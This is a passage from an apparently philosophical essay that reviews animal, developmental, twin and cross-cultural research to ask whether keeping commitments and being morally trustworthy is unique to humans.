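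This is evidence against the old claim that chimpanzees are too competitive to cooperate unless humans arrange it for them. But every chimpanzee that pulled got food, usually within seconds, so incentives are enough to explain the cooperation. Competition for partners can also make chimpanzees more generous. *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024) describes an experiment in which two chimpanzees made offers to a third, who could accept only one. The two proposers raised their offers over successive trials.

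Bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, sometimes cooperate with outsiders. Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck (2023) followed 31 wild adults from two groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo for two years. Members of the two groups groomed each other, formed alliances and shared food, and those that helped their own group most were also the most likely to form ties with helpful members of the other group. Chimpanzees are usually hostile to neighbouring groups, but the bonobos show that cooperation between groups is not unique to humans. Still, the two groups met repeatedly, so a bonobo that shared fruit with an outsider could expect to see her again. Researchers observing wild bonobos can't remove that expectation to test whether the animals would cooperate without it.

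### Monkeys and unequal pay

A partner can be wronged, and not just let down, only if she has some idea of what she is due. The best-known evidence that animals have such an idea comes from Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal (2003), who trained capuchin monkeys to trade a token for a piece of cucumber. When a monkey saw its neighbour get a grape for the same trade, it sometimes refused to trade or threw the cucumber at the experimenter. The main analysis covered five females.

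Brosnan and de Waal interpreted the refusals as inequity aversion, an objection to getting less than someone else. But a monkey might also refuse because the sight of a grape makes cucumber less appealing, whoever gets the grape. The two explanations predict different results when the experimenter shows a grape without giving it to a neighbour.

Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, reanalysed the original data from 23 such studies, with 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. Their main results, for all species together, were:

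| Comparison | Change in the odds of refusal | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Partner gets a better deal, against all other trials | About 1.3 times as high | Yes (p = 0.09) |
| Better food on display, whoever gets it, against no better food | About 1.7 times as high | Unlikely (p = 0.03) |
| Partner gets the better deal, against better food merely on display | No change | Yes (p = 0.99) |

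Ritov and colleagues found no significant effect of inequity in chimpanzees or capuchins, the two species tested most often, when they analysed each species separately. The results fit disappointment better than a sense of unfairness.

These results don't prove that no animal is averse to inequity. The uncertainty around the last comparison is wide enough to allow a modest effect in either direction. Ritov and colleagues obtained data from 23 of the 30 eligible studies, though only one of the missing seven had reported inequity aversion. They also left out all the research on dogs, most of which measures refusals differently, and studies in which the animals worked together. If fairness evolved to keep partners together, it should appear when animals work together.

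A refusal also means less in these experiments than in the human ones. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything, so a refusal punishes the proposer. *Inequity aversion in dogs* points out that an animal that refuses its cucumber makes only itself worse off, because its neighbour keeps the grape.

Ritov and colleagues mention another possibility, that the animal may be disappointed in the experimenter, who could have treated it better, regardless of what the neighbour got. This is closer to Baier's distinction between disappointment and betrayal. If so, animals should refuse food more readily from a person than from a machine. Only two studies in the analysis included both, too few to tell whether the animals were disappointed in the person or in the food.

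### Tomasello's account of human cooperation

Tomasello accepts that chimpanzees choose partners and trust friends, and he helped to run some of the experiments that show it. His claim is that humans alone do things together in a stronger sense. He explains how this came about in several steps:

1. At some point, early humans had to forage with others or starve. They could choose their partners, so poor collaborators went hungry.
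2. This favoured shared intentionality. Partners could form a goal that was "ours" and attend to something together, each knowing that the other knew it too.
3. Partners with a joint goal could make a joint commitment to it. Each then owed it to the other to continue until both had their reward.
4. Later, as groups grew larger and competed with each other, people extended these obligations to everyone in their group. They developed norms that any member could enforce, even when a wrong had been done to someone else.

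The first step is a hypothesis about prehistory, so experiments can't test it directly. Most of the evidence concerns the second and third steps and comes from giving similar tasks to apes and children.

Tomasello describes one experiment on joint attention in which an ape or a child watched a video with an adult. Apes sat closer to someone they had watched a video with than to someone who had watched a different one. Children moved closer when the adult had looked at them just as the video began, as if to say that they were watching it together, but this look made no difference to chimpanzees.

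Another experiment tested how partners form a goal. Two chimpanzees were each eating raisins when bananas appeared some distance away. They could get the bananas only by working together, and a chimpanzee that left its raisins lost them. One chimpanzee usually set off and the other followed. When a barrier made it hard for them to see each other, they succeeded less often. The chimpanzees never called or gestured over the barrier first, though they could have, and human children often did.

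Joint commitment matters most for moral trustworthiness because it makes leaving early a wrong. Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello (2006) had an adult play four cooperative games with children aged 18 to 24 months and with three young human-raised chimpanzees, and suddenly stop during each game. Every child tried at least once to get the adult to resume. None of the chimpanzees did; they ignored the adult or tried to manage alone. In a later study, children tried to bring their partner back even when they could have played the game alone, so they wanted more than the adult's help with the apparatus.

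Three chimpanzees are a small sample, and the adult was the same species as the children but not the chimpanzees. Bonobos complicate the result further. In two studies that Tomasello cites, they prodded a human who stopped playing, much as children do. But when one of those studies paired bonobos with each other, they preferred to play with the object alone. Tomasello suggests that apes need an unusually skilled and willing partner. The behaviour may also depend heavily on what an ape has learned to expect from people.

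In the most direct test, by Greenberg and colleagues, two chimpanzees worked together, but one could get her food halfway through. She nearly always took it and left. In a similar task, children who got their reward first waited to enjoy it and kept working until their partner had one too.

Katharina Hamann and her colleagues (2011) found a related difference in how children and chimpanzees divide what they get. In pairs of three-year-olds, one child ended up with more toys than the other. The children were more likely to even out the shares if they had pulled ropes together to bring in the toys than if they had worked separately or come across the toys. Working together had no such effect on how chimpanzees shared.

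A failure to understand what partners need would not easily explain these results. In a task where each partner required a different tool, most chimpanzees who had both tools gave their partner the one it needed. They were able and willing to help, but didn't treat the partnership as obliging them to stay.

### Apes that signal before they leave

Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes*, argue that researchers have looked only for the product of joint commitment, the feeling that one owes it to a partner to continue, and not for the process by which partners get into and out of an activity. For example, people ending a phone call usually say "okay" a few times and mention that they have to go before they say goodbye. Apes might have some of this process even if they lack the feeling.

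Heesen and colleagues analysed 1,242 bouts of play and grooming among captive chimpanzees and bonobos. They counted a bout as having an entry phase if the animals looked at each other or signalled before starting, and an exit phase if at least one looked or signalled before the bout ended.

| | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Bouts with an entry phase | 90% | 69% |
| Bouts with an exit phase | 92% | 86% |
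| Average length of an exit | 16.8 seconds | 13.6 seconds |
| Exits with mutual gaze or an exchange of signals | 51% | 39% |

Bonobos also had fewer and shorter exit phases with close friends, just as people often put less effort into saying goodbye to a friend than to a stranger. Chimpanzees showed no such difference.

The high totals partly reflect a generous definition, which included exits where only one partner looked or signalled (29% of bonobo exits and 39% of chimpanzee exits). An ape about to stop playing may also glance at its partner to check that the game isn't turning into a fight. Heesen and colleagues think the effect of friendship probably comes from greater alertness around less familiar animals, not from concern for their feelings. The apes also lived in captivity and had plenty of spare time, so wild apes may take less trouble over leaving.

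Researchers have also deliberately interrupted bonobos by calling one animal's name or making noises that suggested food was coming. Bonobos were more likely to resume grooming a partner than to resume grooming themselves or playing alone. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of joint commitment, but Tomasello replies that bonobos may just prefer company. In his view, partners show commitment when they make sacrifices to continue, protest when the other breaks off, or ask permission before leaving. *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions*, which also reports that apes resume interrupted activities, acknowledges that the data alone can't identify the psychological mechanism.

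Tomasello's reply is convincing about those experiments, but his standard is difficult for an ape to meet. Many of the studies with children compare a game that a partner joined with one that the two had explicitly agreed to play. Apologizing and asking permission are also much easier for a creature that can talk, and Tomasello admits that such signs will be hard to find in apes without language. A fairer test might compare how a bonobo reacts when its partner leaves with the usual signals and when it leaves without them. If the bonobo protested only when its partner left without signaling, a preference for company would no longer be enough to explain the protest.

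### How much of the human-only premise survives

Many species cooperate when they benefit from it. Fish behave better when watched, bats build relationships with partners who feed them, and chimpanzees risk losing good food by trusting a friend. But so far, only humans have clearly shown that they will stay to help a partner after getting their own reward, object to a broken agreement as a wrong, or return a favor to an anonymous stranger they will never meet. The premise that only humans are capable of strong cooperation is therefore a reasonable summary of the evidence about living animals.

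The claim that moral trustworthiness is specific to humans is less secure than it sounds, because nobody has yet run the decisive experiment. That experiment would give an animal a single chance to profit by letting down a partner who was counting on it and could never retaliate. Schmelz and colleagues' chimpanzees met part of this condition by giving up food for a partner who had taken a risk, which is one reason to doubt that humans and other apes differ sharply in this respect.

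Apes may also fall short of trustworthiness for a reason that has little to do with goodwill. To meet Karen Jones's condition for trustworthiness, an animal must understand that its partner expects something of it. Tomasello concludes that this kind of thinking about another's thoughts doesn't come naturally to great apes. A chimpanzee can see that its partner needs a tool without thinking that the partner is counting on it to help.

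Even conclusive evidence that apes can't keep commitments wouldn't rule out other non-humans keeping them. Researchers compare humans with apes because comparing close relatives helps to date when a human trait evolved, but other minds may be capable of things that apes are not. Bats and dolphins, for example, evolved echolocation separately, although most of the mammals between them on the family tree never did. If Tomasello is right that dependence on partners made humans cooperative, the same pressure could have acted on another lineage, and Heesen and colleagues suggest looking at social carnivores. Oru, the visitor from another planet, might also have descended from creatures that had to forage together or starve. An ape's difficulty in making an agreement without words wouldn't apply to her or to a language model, whatever else the model might lack.

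The comparisons with apes also don't show how humans acquire the ability. Warneken's chimpanzees grew up among people and still didn't try to bring the adult back, so a human upbringing alone was not enough for them. But the children had grown up among people too, so the experiment can't show whether they would have behaved the same way without adults who took turns with them, finished games and complained when someone walked off.

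## How children come to keep commitments

Researchers can't raise children in isolation to see which parts of trustworthiness still develop, but they can study children too young to have learned much and compare children whose societies teach different things. A trait that appears early and everywhere is more likely to be inherited than one that appears late and varies from place to place, although neither pattern is proof.

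### Toddlers who help strangers

Children help other people before they can say much. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, gave 24 infants aged 18 months chances to help a man they had just met. In one task he dropped a marker and reached for it in vain. In another he had his hands full of magazines and bumped into closed cabinet doors. Each of the ten tasks had a control version in which he had no problem. In the control for the marker task, he threw the marker on the floor on purpose.

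In six of the ten tasks, infants did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man had a problem than when he didn't, so they weren't just handing things over for fun. Of the 24 infants, 22 helped at least once. They helped within about five seconds on average, usually before the man had looked at them or said anything, and they got no reward or praise.

Warneken and Tomasello describe infants' helping as a natural tendency. They argue that infants of 18 months are too young to have received much verbal encouragement to help, and that many of the tasks would have been new to them. But parents can also encourage helping without words, for example by smiling when a baby hands over a spoon. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* reports that infants in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru also help in experiments, though not equally often. That fits an inherited tendency,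 but it also fits learning, since parents in all five countries probably smile at helpful babies.

Picking up a marker also takes very little effort. *Varieties of Young Children's Prosocial Behavior in Zambia* explains that children generally begin to help or comfort people before they begin to give away things they want, although most of the evidence comes from Western and fairly wealthy families. The man with the marker wasn't counting on the infants for anything. The infants' behaviour looks like an early form of the goodwill that Baier requires, but it doesn't show that they would do something because someone depended on them to do it.

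### Whether infants prefer helpers

A more famous finding suggested that moral judgement starts even earlier. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants of 6 and 10 months a character struggling to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the infants could choose between these two, most reached for the helper.

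Later studies have often failed to find this preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the experiment with animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. ManyBabies 4, a much larger replication across many laboratories, didn't find the preference either. Larger samples can't solve every problem with infant research, however. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, an overview of the ManyBabies projects, points out that babies have short attention spans and can't do much, which limits what researchers can learn from any experiment.

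The idea still has some support. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a positive result from an experiment that measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for. Looking may be the more sensitive measure, since an infant reaches only once. The experiment also used a story about a ball, which may produce a larger effect than the one about the hill.

Who is right matters little for the question of trustworthiness. Infants who recognise a good partner have a useful skill, which chimpanzees also have, but they could have it without being good partners themselves, just as a thief can prefer helpful neighbours.

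### Taking leave of a partner

The toddlers in Warneken's cooperative games, who tried to make an adult start playing again, may just have wanted the game to continue. *Young children's understanding of joint commitments* (Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues, 2009) tested whether an agreement makes a difference. In some games, the adult and the child agreed to play together. In others, the adult joined in without asking. When the adult then stopped playing, three-year-olds tried to bring her back, or waited for her, more often if there had been an agreement. Two-year-olds did not distinguish between the two situations.

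*Contractualist Moral Cognition* also describes a second study, in which the researchers tempted three- and four-year-olds away from what they were doing with an adult. The children were more likely to acknowledge leaving, for example by looking at the adult or handing her a tool, if they had made a joint commitment. But they still left, and a glance takes little effort. The result suggests they knew that leaving called for some acknowledgement, but not that a commitment would make them stay.

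In *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments*, Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello (2013) had three-year-olds either agree to do a puzzle with a puppet or do a separate puzzle alongside it. Children who had agreed were more likely to wait for the puppet, help it, and take over its role when necessary. The agreement made no clear difference to whether children told on the puppet for cheating or shared the rewards equally.

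Philosophers may hesitate to call any of this commitment. *The Sense of Commitment* explains that commitment in the strict sense requires one person to express a willingness to do her part, the other to acknowledge it, and both to know that this has happened. Three-year-olds may not understand all of that, but they could still feel that they owe their partner something before they can explain why, much as children use grammar before they can state its rules.

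### Keeping a promise to clean up

A promise is a better test than an invitation to play because the child says exactly what she will do. In *Young children mostly keep, and expect others to keep, their promises*, Kanngiesser, Köymen and Tomasello (2017) ran three studies with a total of 278 children aged three and five. In the first, children helped a partner who had promised to share some stickers. When the partner didn't share them, children of both ages protested.

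That result is ambiguous, since a child who has just lost some stickers has a selfish reason to complain. The other two studies are more useful because keeping the promise was a burden for the child. Kanngiesser and colleagues asked children to promise to continue a cleaning task. Those who promised cleaned for longer than children who had made no promise, and more often mentioned that they had to do it. They also cleaned for longer than children who had only been reminded to clean, so the promise did more than keep the task in mind.

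These children come close to meeting the commitment part of the definition of moral trustworthiness. They did something tedious because they had said they would. But they had promised an adult, and children have many reasons to please adults. To rule those out, an experimenter would have to convince a child that nobody would ever find out how long she had cleaned, which is difficult with a three-year-old and may be unkind.

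Children also learn when it is all right to break a promise. Kanngiesser, Mammen and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children's understanding of justifications for breaking a promise*, gave German children reasons to break a promise they had made. When the children eventually did so, three-year-olds mostly cited something that had just happened, while five-year-olds also appealed to social norms. Five-year-olds thought better of someone who broke a promise to help than of someone who broke it to play. Baier wants a trustworthy person to make the same kind of judgement, and to leave the furniture on the pavement if a mother is suddenly ill.

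By about this age, children also rely on other people's promises. Koomen, Waddington and colleagues (2025), in *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?*, tested 66 British five- and six-year-olds over video calls. Each child had a treat and could get a larger reward if both she and a partner waited. Children held out longer when the partner had promised not to eat his treat than when he said he might eat it. The experiment doesn't show that the children would keep a promise of their own, because the larger reward gave them an incentive to wait.

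### Where societies begin to differ

Most of these children were European. To separate what all children do from what their societies teach them, researchers have to compare children of several ages in several places. Bailey House and colleagues did this in 2013 by asking children to choose between keeping a larger reward and taking a smaller one so that another child could have some too. Young children behaved much alike across very different societies. In middle childhood, from roughly six years onwards, their choices moved towards those of the adults around them, and the differences between societies grew.

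A second study by House and colleagues, in 2020, looked at why children start to behave like local adults. Adults' sharing followed what people in their society judged to be right. Children responded more to being told that a choice was right or wrong when they reached middle childhood, and this change was similar across societies. So children started to follow new norms at about the same age as they started to behave like local adults.

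An inherited readiness to learn norms, combined with norms that each society supplies, explains why children become responsive to norms at similar ages in very different societies, and why those societies have different rules about sharing. If humans inherited a fixed rule about sharing, societies with the same biology should not differ in this way. Learning alone, without an inherited timetable, would give no particular reason for the ages to be similar.

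There are other possible explanations for why children's behaviour changes at similar ages in different societies. In many societies, children get more chores, more freedom and more time with other children at about six or seven, which could change their behaviour in similar ways. General improvements in memory and self-control, which aren't specific to norms, would also happen at similar ages.

Sharing in early childhood also varies somewhat across cultures. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* reviews a comparison of seven cultural groups in which three- and five-year-olds in four of the groups mostly kept everything for themselves. The later rise in sharing also occurs among children who do not go to Western schools. *Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children* (Crittenden and Zes, 2015) reports that older Hadza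 children shared food more often and in larger amounts than younger ones, and that in most pairs who shared, each child gave food to the other.

### An evolved psychology of norms, or a learned one

Many researchers, prominently Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich, think the readiness to learn norms is an adaptation that only humans have. Once early human groups had norms and punished people who broke them, individuals who picked up the local norms quickly would have done better than those who didn't. Over many generations, natural selection would have favoured people who looked for norms, wanted to follow them and got angry at those who didn't. On this view, people inherit this readiness genetically and learn the particular norms from their culture.

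The psychologist Cecilia Heyes disputes the last part. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, takes as her main target an influential model by the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich. In their model, one inherited mechanism detects norms in a child's surroundings and works out what they require. Another stores them and produces a motive to comply, and to punish people who don't. Heyes identifies four kinds of evidence that defenders of such mechanisms rely on, and thinks none of them is enough:

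- *Norms exist in every society.* Societies with similar problems and similar general abilities might have arrived at similar solutions independently.
- *Norms are important.* So is literacy in many societies, and writing is too recent an invention for humans to have evolved a special mechanism for it.
- *Children follow norms early.* This supports inheritance only if children know more than they could have learned by that age, and they have plenty to learn from. Adults praise, scold and pass remarks on other people's behaviour in front of them.
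- *People follow norms even when it doesn't benefit them.* They can learn to do this, too.

The last reply matters most for moral trustworthiness. Heyes uses the example of Victorian children who had to stand up when an adult entered the room. At first a child stands because it earns her a smile. After enough smiles, the feeling of standing up in that situation becomes rewarding in itself, and she does it even when she expects nothing in return. The same general process, which many other species share, could make a child feel good about doing what she promised.

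This explains the habit but not why people think breaking a promise is wrong. To explain that, Heyes proposes a second stage, in which children come to understand what other people expect and learn to reason about what is required or forbidden. They learn these ways of thinking from other people, mainly through conversation, and in the process learn to interpret vague bad feelings as guilt or shame. Heyes calls the result a cognitive gadget, a specialised way of thinking that people develop through social interaction in childhood and inherit through culture, not genes. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* (Monsó and Moore, 2023) describes human norm psychology, on this view, as "a learned product of cultural feedback".

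Heyes cites evidence that children confuse what is common with what is right. When researchers tell children aged 4 to 13 that a group usually listens to one kind of music, the children disapprove of a member who listens to another kind, and may say that it isn't allowed. If children had an evolved mechanism for detecting real obligations, they should not make this mistake so easily. Heyes also cites signs that children's moral reasoning depends on what they hear. Children who use words like "must" and "should" more often tend to have parents who do the same. Older children's reasoning about moral dilemmas develops further when their parents ask what they think and check that they have understood.

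Parents pass on genes as well as vocabulary, so correlations like these can't by themselves show that children's behaviour is entirely learned. Differences between societies are harder to explain by genes. Chinese children begin at three to favour people they have seen helping others, while German children begin only at five. Even so, children in both societies could be using the same inherited mechanism and learning the details at different speeds.

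Heyes suggests a more direct test. Three-year-olds who watch an adult do something with an object often protest if a puppet then does it differently. One told a puppet, "No, it does not go like this!" Defenders of an evolved norm psychology think the child has inferred a rule. Heyes thinks the child may dislike the surprise and have learned that words like "no" and "must" get results. If so, children who are first rewarded for doing the opposite of what adults do should protest when the puppet copies the adult, not when it does something different. If children inherit a drive to find and enforce rules, the rewards should make little difference.

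Heyes's explanation would also cover the children who protested about the stickers, since saying "you promised" is an effective way to get stickers they are owed. It less easily explains the children who kept cleaning, although she could say they had learned to enjoy doing what they had said they would do, or to expect approval for it.

Her critics mostly accept that culture plays a large role, but think she makes the inherited part too simple. In *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology* (2023), the philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that emotion comes in as late as she claims. Vogel and Lockwood argue in *Normative Processing Needs Multiple Levels of Explanation* (2023) that learning about people can differ from learning about things, both in behaviour and in the brain. This is awkward for her theory, in which the same general learning processes handle both, although a difference between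 social and non-social learning would not show that anything is specific to norms.

Heyes doesn't claim to have shown that her account is right. She accepts that humans inherit a greater capacity to learn and remember, an unusual interest in faces and voices, and a stronger response to social rewards such as smiles. Both sides therefore agree that humans learn norms and inherit something that makes this learning possible, but they disagree about whether what humans inherit is specialised for norms. Step 3 of the four-step argument requires people to inherit trustworthiness ready-made, and neither side holds that they do.

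### Twins in the trust game

Twin studies seem to offer a way to determine how much of trustworthiness is inherited. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar conditions, any extra similarity in trustworthiness between identical twins should come from their genes.

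David Cesarini and colleagues applied this method to the trust game in 2008, with one study in the United States and one in Sweden. *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms*, a review of genetic research on social behaviour, gives these correlations between twins, where 0 means no similarity and 1 a perfect match:

| | Identical twins | Fraternal twins |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, United States | 0.13 | 0.07 |
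| Trust, Sweden | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Trustworthiness, United States | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Trustworthiness, Sweden | 0.29 | 0.18 |

Heritability is the share of the differences between people that genetic differences account for. A quick way to estimate it is to double the gap between the two correlations, because identical twins share about twice as much of the relevant genetic variation:

heritability ≈ 2 × (identical − fraternal)

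This calculation puts the heritability of trustworthiness at 40% in the United States and 22% in Sweden, and that of trust at 12% and 48%. These estimates vary too much to take any one of them very seriously. The published heritability figures are lower, at 10% for the American study and 20% for the Swedish one, and the Swedish figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Identical twins were also only weakly similar, perhaps partly because a single decision about money is a noisy measure of character.

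Other twin studies disagree about whether trust is heritable. Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma (2014), in *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust*, found almost no genetic influence. But Wootton, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Genetic Etiology of Trust in Adolescents*, estimated a heritability of 57% for general trust in a sample of over 7,000 British twins. Both studies measured how much people trust others, which is weak evidence of whether they deserve trust themselves. Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015), in *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, came closer to measuring that by asking twins how much they would contribute to a group. They found fairly small genetic effects, which were larger when the twins knew that others had contributed a lot. Genes may therefore matter more to how people respond to generosity than to how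 generous they are at the start.

Even a precise estimate of heritability would not show whether trustworthiness is innate. Suppose the amounts that responders return in a trust game have a variance of 100, with 20 due to genetic differences and 80 to everything else, so that heritability is 20%. If parents and schools began to treat all children alike, the non-genetic variance might fall from 80 to 20. Heritability would then rise to 50%, although nobody's genes had changed. Neither percentage is the share of a person's honesty that comes from their genes.

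A trait can be inherited and have almost no heritability. Humans have two legs because of their genes, but most people with fewer than two lost a leg through accident or disease, so genes explain little of the difference between people. A heritable trait may also have to be learned. Some children learn to read more easily than others partly because of their genes, but no child is born able to read.

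Cesarini's results are evidence that genes contribute to differences between people, but they don't show whether humans inherit the capacity to keep commitments. If all humans inherited the same capacity, twin studies might find a heritability of zero. If people learned it entirely from others, but some learned faster for genetic reasons, the studies might find a high heritability.

### Humans without the motive

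Some people differ from the average much more than twin studies of ordinary volunteers would suggest. People with psychopathy usually grow up among people who keep at least some of their promises, but many are unusually willing to exploit others. At least some of them understand what a promise is, because anyone who manipulates people with false promises has to know what those promises lead people to expect.

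A defender of the human-only premise can fairly reply that a species-specific trait needs to develop only in normal members of the species. Humans inherit sight, for example, even though some people are born blind. Psychopathy is therefore compatible with humans having an inherited capacity for strong cooperation, but it does refute the idea that being human is enough to give someone the motive to cooperate. A person's species is thus at best weak evidence that they will repay a loan.

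Psychopathy may also offer a clue to where the motive to keep commitments comes from. Heyes points to evidence that people with psychopathy have an impairment in general learning, not only in learning about right and wrong. If rewards and reproaches teach most children to care about keeping their word, a child who learns less from them might never come to care. This fits her theory well but doesn't establish it, because the same condition could affect general learning and a specialised norm psychology separately. On either explanation, a person can grow up with the same lessons as everyone else, know what he promised and that someone is counting on him, and still break the promise.

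## How trustworthiness differs between human societies

People with psychopathy are unusual in every society, but ordinary adults also behave differently from one society to another, and in some experiments the differences are large. Since humans everywhere share nearly all their genes, such large differences suggest that the behavior is learned.

Few large comparisons of societies measure moral trustworthiness directly. Most measure closely related behavior, such as how much people give to a stranger or whether they report a die roll honestly.

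### Sharing money with strangers

In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of a sum of money, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. University students in many countries usually offer 40 to 45%. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich tried the game with the Machiguenga, who farm small forest gardens in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26% on average, and responders refused only one offer, even though most were below 30%.

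This result led to a much larger project, which Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reported in 2005 in *'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective*. They ran the ultimatum game with 564 pairs in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The players were anonymous to each other, played once, and divided at least a day's wages in nearly every society. No society behaved as pure self-interest would predict. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to 58%, the达average among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. In two societies in New Guinea, people refused offers above half almost as often as low ones.

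Some contrasts were between very similar people. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, offered 40% in a large camp and 27% in small ones. When one researcher gave the Achuar and the Quichua the same instructions, their average offers were 43% and 25%, respectively. Each sample had fewer than 30 pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Genetic differences are very unlikely to explain the gap between the Hadza camps.

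Henrich and colleagues found that two features accounted for 47% of the differences between societies in average offers. One was how much people's livelihood depended on cooperating outside the immediate family. The other combined involvement in markets, the size of settlements and political complexity. Most of the rankings of societies on these features were rough. The field researchers stood in a line, compared the society each had studied with those studied by the people next to them, and changed places until nobody needed to move.

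For the second round, Henrich (2010) and his team replaced the market ranking with the share of a household's calories that it buys. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* describes experiments with 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of them new to the project. The share of bought food ranged from 0% among the Hadza to 100% in rural Missouri. In the dictator game, where the second player has to accept whatever the first one gives, average gifts ranged from 26% to 47% of the stake. An increase of 20 percentage points in bought food was associated with a gift about 3.4 points larger.

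People in larger communities were also more willing to punish. In the team's statistical model, people in a community of 50 would most often accept any offer, while people in a community of 5,000 would most often refuse any offer below half. Henrich's explanation is that gossip can keep people in line only where everyone knows everyone else.

Villagers and foragers tended to be less generous to an anonymous partner than city dwellers were. This counts against a popular theory that our ancestors evolved generous habits while dealing mainly with relatives and lifelong acquaintances, and that people now misapply those habits to strangers. If that were right, villagers and foragers should be at least as generous as city dwellers.

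A person's society is still a poor predictor of what that person will do, accounting for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers in the first round. Giving money away in the dictator game also shows fairness rather than trustworthiness, because the other player hasn't trusted the giver with anything.

### Punishing people who contribute

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) studied cooperation in groups instead of pairs. They had 1,120 students in 16 cities play a public goods game, in which each of four players gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared project. Each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 between them. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 tokens. If one player keeps all 20 while the others contribute theirs,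 that player ends with 44 and the others with 24 each.

The same four people played ten rounds. In one version, they could also pay a token after each round to take three tokens from another player, who didn't learn who had done it. The average contributions, out of 20, were very different in the two versions:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
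| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Melbourne contributed less than any other group when punishment wasn't possible, but more than twice as much as students in Athens when it was. So the low figure for Athens doesn't show that students there are especially selfish.

The difference came mostly from whom people punished. Students in all the cities fined players who contributed less than they did, to a fairly similar extent. But in some cities they also fined players who had contributed as much as they had or more, and contributions were lowest where this was most common (a correlation of −0.90). A likely reason is revenge, because a free rider who was fined may suspect the biggest contributors of doing it and fine them in the next round. Herrmann also suggests that students in some places saw the other players, who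 were strangers, as outsiders.

Fining contributors was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and in countries where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Cooperation under threat of a fine is weak cooperation, so these results don't measure moral trustworthiness. But they complicate the game theory of incentives, because the same fines worked well in Boston and not at all in Athens.

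### Dice and wallets

Gächter later studied honesty that does not depend on punishment. In *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, Gächter and Schulz (2016) describe an experiment with 2,568 students in 23 countries. Each student sat alone, rolled a die twice in a cup where nobody else could see it, and reported the first roll. The experimenters paid one unit of money for a 1, two for a 2 and so on up to five for a 5, but nothing for a 6.

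Individual lies cannot be detected, but a group's average claim shows how much the group lies. Honest students would claim 2.5 units on average, and students who cared only about money would all claim 5. A subtler way to cheat is to report the better of the two rolls. A student who rolls a 2 and then a 5 can report the 5, which she did at least roll. If everyone did this, the average would be 3.47.

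Most groups were close to that last figure. The country averages ran from 2.96 to 3.96. Gächter and Schulz compared them with an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud, based on data from at least eight years earlier, when the students were too young to have taken part. Students claimed 3.17 on average in countries with little rule-breaking and 3.53 in countries with more. The share who claimed the maximum regardless of their roll was unrelated to the index. People in more corrupt countries seem more likely to bend the rules, but no more likely to tell the most profitable lie.

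Gächter and Schulz also estimated the share of students in each country who were completely honest, which ranged from 4.3% to 87%. They multiplied the share who reported a 6 by six, since a 6 paid nothing and few people would lie to report one. With about 110 students per country, one extra 6 raises the estimate by more than five percentage points, so chance could explain a good part of this range.

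The best-known study of honesty outside the laboratory is *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), for which Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *People Are Surprisingly Honest About Returning Lost Wallets*, an assistant took the wallet to the front desk of a bank, museum, hotel or similar place, said he had found it on the street and was in a hurry, and asked the employee to take care of it.

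Employees were more likely to contact the owner of a lost wallet if it contained money. Scientific American reports that the rate rose from 40% without money to 51% with it. The rate was 72% when the wallet contained $94.14, an amount the researchers tried in only three countries. Employees also wrote more often when the wallet contained a key, which is useless to anyone but its owner. PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets* presents this as a hint of altruism. Rates differed widely between countries. According to the University of Zurich's press release on idw, the average was between 8% and 20% in countries such as China, Peru, Kazakhstan and Kenya.

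Critics have questioned what these figures measure. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, points out that employees could see the assistant had decided not to keep the wallet, which may have prompted them to be honest too. A more serious problem is that the researchers measured honesty by whether employees emailed the owner, so an employee who locked the wallet in a drawer and waited for someone to ask for it would have counted as dishonest.

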